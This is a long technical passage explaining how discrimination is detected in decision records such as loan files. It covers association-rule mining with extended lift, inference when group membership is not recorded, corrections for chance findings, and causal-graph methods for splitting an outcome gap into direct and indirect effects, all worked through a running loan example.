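An item is a feature with a particular value, such as "neighbourhood = South". The conditions of a classification rule are items, as in "South, low income → refuse". A rule's support is the share of all records that meet its conditions and have its decision. Its confidence is the share of records meeting the conditions that also have the decision. In the loan example, 280 of the 1,000 applicants live in the South and have a low income, and the bank refuses 224 of them, so the rule has a support of 22.4% and a confidence of 80%.

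The number of possible combinations of items grows very quickly with the number of features and values. The loan example has three features and a decision, each with two values, which allows 80 combinations. Twenty features with four values each would allow about 95 trillion.

Programs such as Apriori avoid counting most of these combinations by setting a minimum support, since adding an item to a combination can never make it more common. Suppose the minimum is 5%. Only 40 applicants, or 4%, belong to group B, live in the North and have a high income, so the program drops that combination. It also skips every longer combination that contains it, such as the one that adds refusal by the bank. The program turns the remaining combinations, called frequent, into rules by dividing the support of the whole combination by the support of its conditions.

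A high minimum support keeps the number of rules manageable but excludes rules about small subgroups. Lowering it lets the search find those rules, along with many patterns that arose by chance.

### Extended lift and the threshold alpha

The analyst first lists the items that mark protected groups, such as "sex = female". Pedreschi and colleagues call these items potentially discriminatory. The list can include combinations of items, because a disadvantage may affect pregnant women, for example, but not women in general.

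The program then takes each rule that contains a listed item and compares it with its base rule, which is the same rule without that item. The conditions that remain are the context. Extended lift is the ratio of the two confidences:

extended lift = confidence(group, context → decision) / confidence(context → decision)

In an invented example from the 2010 paper, a lender rates 25% of applicants in New York City as bad credit risks, but 75% of Black applicants there. The extended lift is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The analyst chooses a threshold, alpha, and the program reports every rule whose extended lift is at least alpha, so it would report this rule if alpha were 3.

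The loan example gives the following results for refusals.

| Context | Refused, all applicants | Refused, group B | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 62% | 1.24 |
| High income | 33.2% | 44% | 1.33 |
| Low income | 66.8% | 74% | 1.11 |
| North | 33.2% | 38% | 1.14 |
| South | 66.8% | 68% | 1.02 |

With alpha set to 1.2, the program would report group B among all applicants and among those with high incomes, but not among those with low incomes. The refusal rates of A and B differ by 18 percentage points at both income levels, but the same difference produces a smaller ratio when refusals are common.

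The figure for the South is low partly because the base rate includes group B, which makes up 80% of the applicants there. Even if the bank refused every southern applicant in B and approved every one in A, the extended lift would be only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Extended lift can never exceed 1 divided by the group's share of the context, so it works best when the group is a small minority there. This limits its use for detecting redlining, where the affected group typically makes up most of the neighbourhood.

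A variant called selective lift avoids this ceiling by dividing the protected group's rate by the comparison group's. For the loan example as a whole, this gives 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses selective lift to identify subgroups at risk of discrimination.

As with the outcome ratio, the result depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. Among people in the German credit data who wanted a used car and had no current account, 96.3% had a good rating, compared with 84.6% of the women in this group who were not single. The extended lift for good ratings is 0.88, which looks mild. For bad ratings it is 4.15, because 15.4% of these women had one, against 3.7% of the whole group. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore recommend calculating both and keeping the larger, which they call strong alpha-protection. But there were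 only 13 such women, and the 4.15 is based on the two who had bad ratings.

### When the records omit the group

When the data do not record group membership, the analyst has to use background knowledge, such as a census, to link other features to the group. Pedreschi and colleagues showed in 2008 that deleting the protected attributes does not necessarily prevent discrimination, because such knowledge exists.

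In the New York example, suppose the records have no column for race. The lender gives a bad rating to 25% of applicants in the city but to 95% of those in neighbourhood 10451. According to a census, 80% of people in that neighbourhood are Black. Out of every 100 applicants there, 80 would be Black and 5 would have a good rating. Even if all 5 were Black, the other 75 Black applicants would have a bad rating. The rate for Black applicants in the neighbourhood is therefore at least 75 / 80 = 93.75%, which is 3.75 times the rate for the city. Ruggieri and colleagues round these figures to 94% and 3.7.

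The general result, which Ruggieri and colleagues prove in an appendix, needs three shares, all measured within the same context:

- d is the share of the neighbourhood's applicants whom the lender refuses.
- g is the share of the neighbourhood's applicants who belong to the protected group.
- n is the share of the protected group's applicants who live in the neighbourhood.

If d and g add up to more than 1, some applicants in the neighbourhood must be both refused and members of the group. They make up at least d + g − 1 of the neighbourhood. Dividing by g turns this into a share of the group members who live there:

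refusal rate for group members in the neighbourhood ≥ (d + g − 1) / g

To cover the whole group, the analyst must allow for members who live elsewhere. The records show nothing definite about them, so the worst case is that the lender refused none of them. Only the share n then counts:

refusal rate for the whole group ≥ n(d + g − 1) / g

Dividing either result by the base refusal rate gives a lower bound on the extended lift.

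In the loan example, the rule "South → refuse" has a confidence of 0.668, compared with a base refusal rate of 0.5. B makes up 80% of southern applicants, and 80% of B live in the South.

| | Refusal rate, lower bound | Refusal rate, true | Extended lift, lower bound | Extended lift, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B in the South | 0.585 | 0.68 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| All of group B | 0.468 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

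For group B as a whole, the bound is below 1, so the analyst could not conclude that B fares worse than average, although it does. The bound is weak because it must hold for every possible division of the refusals between the groups. The bank approved 166 people in the South. In the worst case, all of them belonged to B, leaving 234 refusals among B's 400 applicants there. But then the bank would have refused all 100 southern applicants from A, the opposite of what an analyst looking for discrimination against B would suspect.

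An analyst could get a more useful figure by assuming that the bank refuses both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood. The estimate for group B would then be 0.8 × 0.668 + 0.2 × 0.332 = 0.60, close to the true 0.62. It is slightly too low because members of B also have lower incomes. Unlike the bound, this estimate depends on the assumption, which would be false if the bank treated the groups differently within a neighbourhood.

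The bound can be accurate when a feature identifies the group closely. Ruggieri and colleagues tested it on the German credit data by hiding the protected items and checking the result against them. They looked at people with a troubled credit history, low savings, no current account and nearly three years or more at the same address. Among them, 2.7% had a bad rating, compared with 16.7% of those aged about 30 or under. The researchers assumed that at least 95% of these younger people were women who were not single, and that at least 70% of such women were in the younger group. The bound on the extended lift for these women was 3.19, and the true value was 3.37.

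Small errors in the background knowledge can change the bound a great deal, however. When Ruggieri and colleagues lowered the 95% to 90%, the bound fell from 3.19 to 1.93. Lowering the 70% by a twentieth reduced it only to 3.03. The bound therefore depends most on the group's share of the people in the neighbourhood, or of those with whatever other feature is used. A census measures this share among residents, but loan applicants may be a different mix.

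A second theorem covers features with only two values. Among single men in the German data who rented their homes, wanted a new car and had worked for one to four years, 90% had a good rating, including all of those who were not foreign workers. If exactly half were foreign workers, 80% of them must have had a good rating, because the average of 100% and 80% is 90%. They were therefore twice as likely as the whole group to have a bad rating (20% against 10%), which is the correct figure. If the analyst knew only that the share of foreign workers was between 49.5% and 50.5%, the guaranteed value of this ratio, called the lift, would fall from 2 to 1.62.

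### Results on two loan datasets

For their main experiment on the German credit data, Ruggieri and colleagues treated four groups as protected: women who were not single, people over about 52, foreign workers, and people who were unemployed or were unskilled non-residents. They first divided numeric features such as age into ranges. The table shows how many rules they obtained from only 1,000 records, and how long this took on an ordinary desktop computer.

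| Minimum support | Rules with a protected item | Rules without one | Time to extract rules | Time to score them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.45 million | 1.27 million | 38 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| 0.5% | 6.4 million | 5.3 million | 163 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 0.3% | 20.0 million | 15.9 million | 519 seconds | 165 seconds |

The times exclude the initial search for frequent combinations, which existing programs handle. The main obstacle is the number of rules, not computing power. A program can produce 20 million rules about protected groups in minutes, but that is too many for anyone to read.

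Among the rules that the paper quotes, extended lift rises as the number of people falls.

| Protected group and context | Bad ratings in the group | Bad ratings in the context | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who were not single, among skilled workers with real estate and 1–4 years in their job | 11 of 23 | 20% | 2.39 |
| People over 52, among those with two existing loans and 1–4 years in their job | 5 of 5 | 28% | 3.60 |
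| Women over 52 who were not single, among people buying a used car | 3 of 3 | 16.5% | 6.06 |
| People over 52, among those with high savings and 1–4 years in their job | 2 of 2 | 11% | 9 |

Some rules showed favourable treatment instead. All five women who were not single, had recently started a job and had neither known property nor a guarantor received a good rating, a rate 2.14 times the average for people in that context. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest that such a rule might reflect affirmative action, but because it covers only five people, it might equally reflect chance.

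Ruggieri and colleagues also tested how many discriminatory rules an analyst could infer with the protected items removed. At a minimum support of 0.3%, they could establish 390 rules with a lift of at least 4 using only the first theorem. But this test used about 24 million background rules, calculated from the items they had hidden, and they expect a real analyst to have only thousands. When they allowed only background rules with up to three conditions, the strongest result was a pair of rules with a lift of 2.45. So the theorem can reveal severe disadvantage, but only to an analyst with unusually detailed knowledge of who lives where and in what circumstances.

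The second dataset comes from a 1999 data-mining competition held by the PKDD conference. It describes 827 bank loans using 15 features and records whether each borrower repaid without difficulty. Since repayment is the borrower's behaviour, the dataset contains no decision that could be discriminatory. Ruggieri and colleagues used it to look for patterns that a lender might turn into a discriminatory policy. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging people by the average performance of their group.

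The protected groups were women and people over about 56. In districts with high crime, older borrowers with no credit card and a loan of 31 to 42 months had trouble repaying 50% of the time, 6.17 times the average for that context. In another rule, this ratio, called the lift, was 3.47 for older women in districts with particular levels of pay and entrepreneurship. The support figures imply that each rule is based on about three borrowers who had trouble repaying.

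The same file shows how a lender could disadvantage older people without using their age. Among borrowers with loans of 31 to 42 months in areas of high crime and unemployment, 6% had trouble repaying, compared with 25% of those in districts with only one or two cities. A bank might decide to stop lending in those districts. But all the borrowers in this group who lived there were over 56, and they made up 80% of the group's older borrowers. Ruggieri and colleagues give a lower bound of 4.2 on the lift for older borrowers, but their formula gives 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.06 = 3.3, because a fifth of the older borrowers lived elsewhere. The percentages could also come from as few as 16 borrowers, only one of whom had trouble repaying.

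### Small subgroups and chance findings

The main advantage of rule mining is that it can find discrimination hidden by an overall average. Suppose a bank approves half of its male and half of its female applicants. Among 200 car loan applicants, it refuses 18 of the 20 women over 60 and half of everyone else. A test comparing men's and women's overall approval rates would find no difference, but the rule "woman, over 60, car loan → refuse" would have a confidence of 90%. The base refusal rate for car loans would be 54%, so the extended lift would be 1.67.

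A search this wide also finds coincidences. If 16.5% of the used-car buyers in the German data had been rated as bad risks at random, any three of them would all have a bad rating about once in 220 cases. Taken alone, the rule about three older women would therefore look significant. But it is one of up to 20 million rules about protected groups, and many others would look as strong by chance. Even with the smaller set of 1.45 million rules, testing each at the 5% level could produce about 72,500 false alarms if group membership made no difference anywhere.

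Many of the rules also describe the same people. If the three women had five other traits in common, an analyst could add any selection of those traits to the conditions without changing who met them. The resulting 32 rules about the same three women could easily look like a widespread pattern. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) offers a partial remedy. It calculates how much each condition contributes to a subgroup's departure from the average, which helps an analyst see which conditions matter.

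Analysts can examine only the top of such a list, so the choice of ranking measure matters. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, compared the 1,000 highest-ranked rules from the German credit data under several measures. Among the main measures, the overlap was smallest between the ratio of refusal rates, which they associate with EU law, and the ratio of approval rates, which they associate with US law. An analyst using the approval ratio would miss a rule under which the protected group was refused nearly eight times as often as the comparison group. Ranking by extended lift would miss the rule with the highest refusal ratio, 9.5. All the measures agree on whether a group is worse off in a given context, but they rank the contexts differently.

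### Testing the rules

One way to account for chance is to attach a measure of uncertainty to every rule. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) treat each rule as a small table of counts and apply standard statistical methods for proportions. For example, if three out of three ratings are bad, an exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 29% to 100%, so the extended lift could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 6.06.

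This is a useful warning about the size of the effect, but it does not solve the problem of multiple testing. The whole interval lies above the base rate of 16.5%, so the rule still appears significant. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 million rules, the threshold becomes 2.5 in a billion. Even a subgroup whose members all had bad ratings would need at least 11 members to pass, so the correction would remove most of the small subgroups that the search was meant to find.

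Shuffling the data gives a less crude correction because it accounts for overlap between the rules. *Characterizing Discriminative Patterns* (2011), which concerns pattern mining in general, recommends reassigning the outcomes at random and checking which patterns still appear. An analyst might do this 1,000 times, note the strongest rule each time, and trust a rule from the original data only if it was stronger than 95% of those. For discrimination, it would be better to shuffle group membership among people with the same justified features, because shuffling the decisions among everyone would also erase the legitimate effect of income.

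Analysts can also search with one method and test with another. In *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, a study of gender bias in research funding, Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013) used mining to find suspicious contexts and regression to test their significance. They point out that regression alone can only test a hypothesis about the whole dataset. The combination helps most when the test uses fresh records, because picking the most extreme contexts in a table and testing them on the same table will make the results look stronger than they should.

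Ruggieri and Turini, in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, generalised that study into a procedure that begins with individuals. For example, the program finds the most similar women and the most similar men in the records for each woman, and compares the two groups' refusal rates. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it labels her a victim of discrimination. It then mines rules that describe the labelled women, and the analyst validates the best of these with logistic regression. The procedure makes it less likely that a rule merely reflects differences in qualifications, but it can miss redlining if the program counts neighbourhood when deciding who is similar.

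### Subgroup search in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods look for the single worst-treated subgroup instead of listing every rule above a threshold. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes a measure that compares two sets of records, such as approved and refused applicants, and finds the subgroup whose share differs most between them. In the loan example, group B makes up 38% of approvals and 62% of refusals, a discrepancy of 0.24. The number of records the measure needs grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes, although the number of subgroups grows exponentially. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) describes a Python toolkit that includes the measure.

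The toolkit's developers stress that data can look fair for each attribute separately and still be biased against a combination of attributes. Suppose a bank approves 70% of young women and older men but only 30% of young men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for men, for women, for young people and for older people.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that this measure picks out the same subgroup as an older one, which multiplies a subgroup's departure from the average by its share of the population. The older measure equals this one multiplied by a constant, the approval rate times the refusal rate. In the loan example, B is half of the applicants and its approval rate is 0.12 below average, so the older measure gives 0.06. Dividing that by the constant, 0.5 × 0.5, gives 0.24 again.

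Weighting by size avoids the many tiny subgroups that extended lift produces, but it can overlook small subgroups with large disparities. The three older women who wanted used cars make up 1% of the 300 bad risks in the German data and none of the 700 good ones, so their discrepancy would be only 0.01. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) raises the same concern about small subgroups and proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a significance test, so that a disparity counts as a violation only if sampling noise can't plausibly explain it.

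*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor who tests many subgroups will flag some by chance. To address this multiple testing problem, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines several tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. This is less strict than trying to avoid any false alarms, so it is more likely to find real disparities. However, its simulations divide 1,000 observations among 26 non-overlapping groups, which is a much easier problem than testing millions of overlapping rules.

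Better statistical methods cannot make up for having too little data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a point beyond which the uncertainty about a subgroup's disparity is larger than the disparity itself. It proposes counting only the part of a disparity that sampling variation cannot explain, but its experiments cover at most a few hundred subgroups and its test does not yet correct for the number of subgroups. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risk of disease, found its largest gaps between combinations of race and insurance status. These gaps averaged 0.70, larger than for any single attribute, but the audit had not tested their statistical significance, and the smallest subgroups formed by combining attributes contained only 30 to 45 patients.

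Larger datasets would help more. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) applies rule mining to US mortgage records, which cover more than 10 million applications a year and include race and sex. A subgroup making up 0.3% of one year's records would contain 30,000 applications, while the same share of the German credit data is three people. With that many applications, chance would rarely be a plausible explanation for a large difference, but unrecorded differences between borrowers still could be.

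### Rules and causes

A rule does not show why a group fares worse, even when the rule is certainly not due to chance. The bank in the loan example never consults group membership, yet "group B, high income → refuse" has an extended lift of 1.33. In Pedreschi and colleagues' terminology, this would be direct discrimination because the table records the group, although the disadvantage arises because most of B live in the South. As with regression, adding neighbourhood removes the disparity, and the extended lift falls to exactly 1.

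Some recent rule-based work tries to capture how group membership leads to a decision. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) changes a person's protected attribute, lets related features change with it, and checks whether a program's decision changes. In a test program with discrimination built in, it recovered a rule in which ethnicity affected college rank and college rank affected hiring. But a single rule may cover few of the discriminatory cases. In one comparison, the best of 95 rules covered 301 of 2,235, or about 13%.

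*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) separates finding disparities from explaining them. It first uses a version of Apriori to find sufficiently large subpopulations, defined only by attributes that people cannot change, in which outcomes differ between groups. It then looks for causes of the difference within each subpopulation. The second step requires the analyst to know or assume which features affect which others, and a list of rules does not contain that information.

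## Causal graphs that trace the path from group to decision

A causal graph sets out an analyst's assumptions about which features affect which others, as arrows that never form a loop. In the loan example, group membership affects where applicants live and what they earn, and the bank decides on those two features alone, so the graph has two paths:

- group → neighbourhood → loan
- group → income → loan

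The graph has no direct arrow from group to loan because the bank's staff never consult group membership. Neighbourhood and income are mediators, meaning that they lie between the cause (group) and the outcome (loan). An analyst can use the graph to work out how much of the 24-point gap in approval rates arises through each path.

### Seeing and intervening

The bank approves 66.8% of applicants from the North and 33.2% of those from the South, a difference of 33.6 points. Moving an applicant from the South to the North would raise their chance of a loan by only 30 points. The other 3.6 points arise because northerners more often belong to group A and therefore more often have high incomes. Group membership is a confounder because it affects both where people live and, through income, whether they get a loan.

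Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory, writes "do" for an intervention that sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. P(approved | North) is the approval rate among applicants who live in the North. P(approved | do(North)) is the rate the bank would have if someone moved every applicant there and changed nothing else. Half of all applicants have high incomes, so the second rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. For the South it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

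The general method starts from a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(group, neighbourhood, income, loan) = P(group) × P(neighbourhood | group) × P(income | group) × P(loan | neighbourhood, income)

To model an intervention, the analyst deletes the factor for the variable being set and puts the chosen value into the others. Setting everyone's group to g, and writing n for neighbourhood and i for income, gives

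P(approved | do(g)) = sum over n and i of P(n | g) × P(i | g) × P(approved | n, i)

The result is 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B, the same as the observed rates, because nothing in the graph causes group membership. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, note that the total effect of group in such a graph is the gap in outcomes between the groups. The causal analysis adds a way to divide that gap between paths.

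### Path-specific effects

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen paths. To find the part that runs through neighbourhood, the analyst supposes that members of B lived in the North as often as members of A but kept their own incomes:

effect through neighbourhood = [sum over n and i of P(n | A) × P(i | B) × P(approved | n, i)] − P(approved | B)

The sum is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the effect is 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18. Giving members of B the incomes of A but keeping their neighbourhoods the same would raise their approval rate to 0.44, an effect of 0.06. The direct effect is the change in their approval rate if the bank were told that they belonged to A, with their neighbourhoods and incomes unchanged. It is 0, because the bank ignores group.

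The 0.18 matches the unexplained difference found by comparing applicants with similar incomes. That comparison would have given the same figure if the bank had ignored neighbourhood and openly marked down members of B, but the path-specific effects would have differed.

In this example the parts add up to the total of 0.24, but they don't always. Suppose the bank approved every high-income applicant in the North and nobody else. It would approve 48% of A and 8% of B, a gap of 0.40. The effect through neighbourhood would be 0.24 and the effect through income 0.04. The remaining 0.12 comes from people who would need both changes to get a loan, so it can't be assigned to either path alone.

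### When the data cannot settle an effect

Some path-specific effects are impossible to calculate even from unlimited data and a correct graph. Suppose that income also affects where people live, because homes in the North cost more. Income now lies on two paths:

- group → income → neighbourhood → loan, which passes through the redlining feature
- group → income → loan, which does not

To isolate the redlining effect, the analyst must give each member of B two incomes. The first path uses the income they would have had as a member of A, and the second uses their actual income. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl named a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it takes different values on different paths, like a witness who changes their story. They proved in 2005 that the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if the graph contains no such variable. Nobody's record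 contains both incomes, so the data cannot show how often a given pair of incomes would occur in the same person.

The effect can still be narrowed to a range. Take the bank that approves only high-income northerners, and suppose that in group A 90% of people with high incomes live in the North, as do 65% of the rest. In B the figures are 35% and 10%. Since 40% of B have high incomes, the bank approves 0.4 × 0.35 = 14% of B. If everyone in B with a high income would also have had one as a member of A, the redlining path alone would raise B's approval rate to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. If none of them would have, it would raise the rate to 0.4 × 0.65 = 26%. The effect is between 12 and 22 percentage points.

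Zhang, Wu and Wu's later, longer paper, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, derives a general formula for such bounds. The formula is easier to compute but gives much looser bounds, because it lets the features on the affected paths take whatever values are most or least favourable. In this example the bounds are −0.14 and 0.26, so they don't establish that the effect harms B.

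### Two censuses, two verdicts

In their 2017 paper, Zhang and colleagues turned these ideas into a test. Direct discrimination is the effect along the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. Indirect discrimination is the effect along every path that passes through at least one redlining feature. Either effect counts as discrimination if it exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.05 and attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. Their reading is doubtful, since the Sex Discrimination Act referred only to whether a "considerably smaller" proportion of women could comply with a requirement.

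The test used sex as the protected attribute and marital status as the redlining feature in both the Adult data and the 2001 Dutch census.

| Dataset | Outcome | Direct effect | Indirect effect through marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Dutch census, 2001 | Occupation | 0.220 | 0.001 |

By their criterion, women in the Adult data face indirect but not direct discrimination, while women in the Dutch data face direct but not indirect discrimination. Comparing outcomes would have shown a large gap in both datasets but could not have distinguished the two patterns.

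The Adult figure needs careful interpretation. A path counts as redlining if it includes marital status anywhere, so a path from marital status through working hours to income would count even if an employer could justify paying more for longer hours. The file also lists more than eight times as many husbands as wives. No real population of married workers is so lopsided, so much of the "effect" of sex on marital status probably reflects how the records were selected. The 2017 paper also gives the size of the dataset as 65,123, which is too high by 16,281. The file's separate test portion has exactly that many records, which suggests that the researchers counted them twice. The later paper gives the correct total and reports the same effects.

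Marital status was also a convenient choice, because when Zhang and colleagues treated other features in the Adult dataset as redlining attributes, each one created a recanting witness, and they could give only bounds on the effect.

| Redlining feature | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.114 | 0.361 |
| Working hours | −0.027 | 0.072 |
| Occupation | −0.069 | 0.039 |
| Relationship | −0.086 | 0.015 |
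| Type of employer | −0.014 | 0.016 |

For the last three, the upper bound rules out an effect against women above 0.05. For education, the data are compatible with anything from a sizeable advantage for women to a disadvantage twice the one found for marital status.

The same framework can remove discrimination from a dataset. The program changes the probability of each decision as little as possible while keeping both effects at or below 0.05, then generates new records. On Adult, this reduced the indirect effect from 0.175 to 0.049. Two classifiers trained on the new records made predictions with an indirect effect of about 0.04 and were right 80.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested Feldman and colleagues' method, which alters the other features until nobody can predict sex from them. It reduced the indirect effect in the training data to 0.050, but the classifiers' predictions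 still had an indirect effect of about 0.17.

The 2017 paper concluded that only its own approach could ensure fair predictions. The later paper weakens that claim with results on the Dutch data, where four classifiers trained on corrected records still showed direct effects of 0.059 to 0.103, all above the threshold.

### How a program learns a graph

Zhang and colleagues built their graphs from data with the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which works out arrows from patterns of statistical independence. The algorithm first connects every pair of variables. It then tests whether each pair is independent, first on its own, then with one other variable held constant, then two, and so on. It removes the line between any pair that it finds to be independent.

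With enough data from the loan example, the program would remove the line between group and loan, because the two are independent once neighbourhood and income are held constant. It would also remove the line between neighbourhood and income, because they are independent within each group. The program must then find the directions of the four remaining lines.

The program can work out the direction of two of the arrows by looking for colliders, which are variables with arrows pointing in from two unconnected causes. Holding a collider constant makes its causes dependent. For example, within each group, southerners who got a loan are more likely to have a high income than northerners who got one, because something must have made up for their address. Neighbourhood and income become independent when group is held constant, without also holding the loan decision constant, so the program infers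 that both point towards the loan decision.

The other two lines stay undirected. Three graphs predict exactly the same independences, and they disagree completely about discrimination.

| Graph | Effect of group through neighbourhood | Effect of group through income |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood ← group → income | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Neighbourhood → group → income | 0 | 0.06 |
| Income → group → neighbourhood | 0.18 | 0 |

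More data would not show which of the three graphs is right, because all three fit the table perfectly. Statisticians call such a set a Markov equivalence class. To choose between the graphs, the analyst has to add outside knowledge, usually about time. For example, a person's address cannot have caused their membership in a group they were born into. Zhang and colleagues added this knowledge by sorting features into tiers and forbidding arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. In the Adult dataset, the first tier contained sex, age, race and native country, the second contained education and marital status, and the third contained everything else.

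The tests can also be wrong when data are limited. Among the 1,000 applicants, the groups' approval rates differ by six points within each neighbourhood, 68% against 62% in the North and 38% against 32% in the South. These differences are not statistically significant, so PC could attribute the link between group and loan to neighbourhood alone. That error can produce an arrow from the loan decision to income.

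Other algorithms make different assumptions. Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, explain the main ones:

- FCI extends PC to allow for hidden common causes, and marks the arrows it cannot settle.
- GES starts with no arrows, then adds and removes them to improve a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.
- LiNGAM can find the direction of every arrow, but only if relationships are linear and the random variation does not follow a bell curve.

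LiNGAM uses an asymmetry in prediction errors to tell cause from effect. If Y is a multiple of X plus uniform noise, the errors in predicting Y from X are unrelated to X, but the errors in predicting X from Y depend on Y. This asymmetry disappears when the noise is bell-shaped.

Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues tested the algorithms on 100,000 artificial records generated from a known graph with seven arrows in *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), a shorter version of the study. PC, FCI and GES found all seven connections and the direction of four. LiNGAM recovered the whole graph when the noise was uniform, but made mistakes when it was bell-shaped. This check is impossible on real data because nobody knows the true graph.

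### How the verdict changes with the graph

Earlier causal studies of fairness had mostly assumed a graph or accepted the one the PC algorithm produced. Binkytė and colleagues instead ran several algorithms on the same public datasets, tried every permitted direction for the undirected edges, and recalculated the effects each time. A positive value for an effect means a disadvantage for the protected group.

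| Dataset and protected attribute | Algorithm | Range of the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | PC | −0.064 to 0.096 |
| COMPAS, race | GES | −0.018 to 0.084 |
| COMPAS, race | FCI | 0 |
| Adult, sex | PC and FCI | −0.003 to 0.184 |
| Adult, sex | GES | 0.119 or more |

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and the dataset describes defendants in Broward County, Florida. The outcome was whether they reoffended within two years, and the redlining features were age and sex. Reversing only the arrow between race and age in the PC graph changed an indirect effect against non-white defendants into one in their favour. Results for direct discrimination also differed between algorithms, as the PC and FCI graphs had an arrow from race to reoffending and the GES graph did not.

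In the Adult dataset, the wide range again depended largely on age. If sex affects age, the path from sex through age to income counts as redlining and the indirect effect can be as large as 0.184, but that path does not exist if age affects sex. PC found no direct arrow from sex to income here, although Zhang and colleagues found a small direct effect using the same algorithm and significance level (0.01). They used more features and reduced each to two categories.

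Some of this disagreement comes from implausible graphs that contain an arrow from sex to age or from age to sex, although neither causes the other. The two are associated in the dataset because of which people it includes. An analyst could forbid both arrows, but would then have to attribute the association to a hidden common cause or to the selection of records, and PC and GES assume that neither is present.

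Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues report that different algorithms produced very different graphs from the German credit data, which cover too few people for confident tests. GES found no path from sex to default, so every effect was zero. FCI found one path, through the size of the loan, which the researchers treated as a legitimate explanation. A specialised causal network devised by Bonchi and colleagues also had one path, but it ran through age, so the effect counted as indirect discrimination. With PC, the total effect ranged from 0.021 to 0.074, depending on the arrow between sex and age. On the Dutch census, however, all the algorithms found a total effect of roughly 0.3 against women.

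The two research teams also disagree about paths that pass through both a redlining feature and a justified one. Zhang and colleagues classify such a path as discriminatory, while Binkytė and colleagues classify it as explained. In Adult, the path from sex through education and marital status to income would therefore count against the employer in the first study and in the employer's favour in the second, even if both had learned the same graph.

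Omitting an arrow from a causal graph can distort an audit more than adding a false one. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 credit applicants with direct discrimination by gender. They measured the share of applicants whose predicted decision would change if their gender changed along forbidden paths only. This share was 0.430 with the correct graph. It fell to 0.012 when they omitted the arrow from gender to the decision, and rose only to 0.445 when they added a false arrow elsewhere. The fall is almost guaranteed, because a method that assumes no direct effect cannot find one, but it shows how a lender could pass such an audit by submitting a graph without that arrow.

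A causal measure can also exceed the outcome gap. On the German credit data, Kareem and Çeliktaş assumed a direct arrow from sex to the outcome and obtained a harm rate of 0.204, more than twice the outcome gap of 0.087. However, none of the algorithms that Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues had tried on these data found that arrow. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the harm rate counts every changed decision, while changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap.

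### Business necessity

Analysts can depend less on a detailed graph by drawing a simpler one. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024), Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim sort all features into four blocks: the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators that the protected attribute may affect, and confounders that it does not affect. The analyst does not need to know the arrows within a block, and can use this "standard fairness model" to divide an outcome gap into a direct effect, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious effect that arises because the confounders are related to both group and outcome.

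Plečko and Bareinboim connect these parts to American law. A direct effect corresponds to disparate treatment, and the indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact. A defendant can then justify using particular features as a business necessity, and the effect through those features no longer counts as discrimination. In the loan example, the indirect effect is the whole 0.24. If the bank can justify using income but not neighbourhood, the 0.06 through income is excused and the remaining 0.18 still counts. This follows the structure of a legal claim better than a single threshold does, because the court decides which features are necessary and the analyst calculates the effect accordingly. But separating income from neighbourhood requires splitting the block of mediators, so the analyst again needs to know or assume how the two affect each other.

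### Bounds on what hidden causes could change

When variables share hidden causes, many different causal models may fit the same records. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. They first learn a graph with FCI and use background knowledge to rule out implausible arrows. They prove that a limited number of values for each hidden cause is enough to reproduce any possible data and the effect of interest, even though a hidden cause could take any number. Their program then draws thousands of complete models that fit the records, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects.

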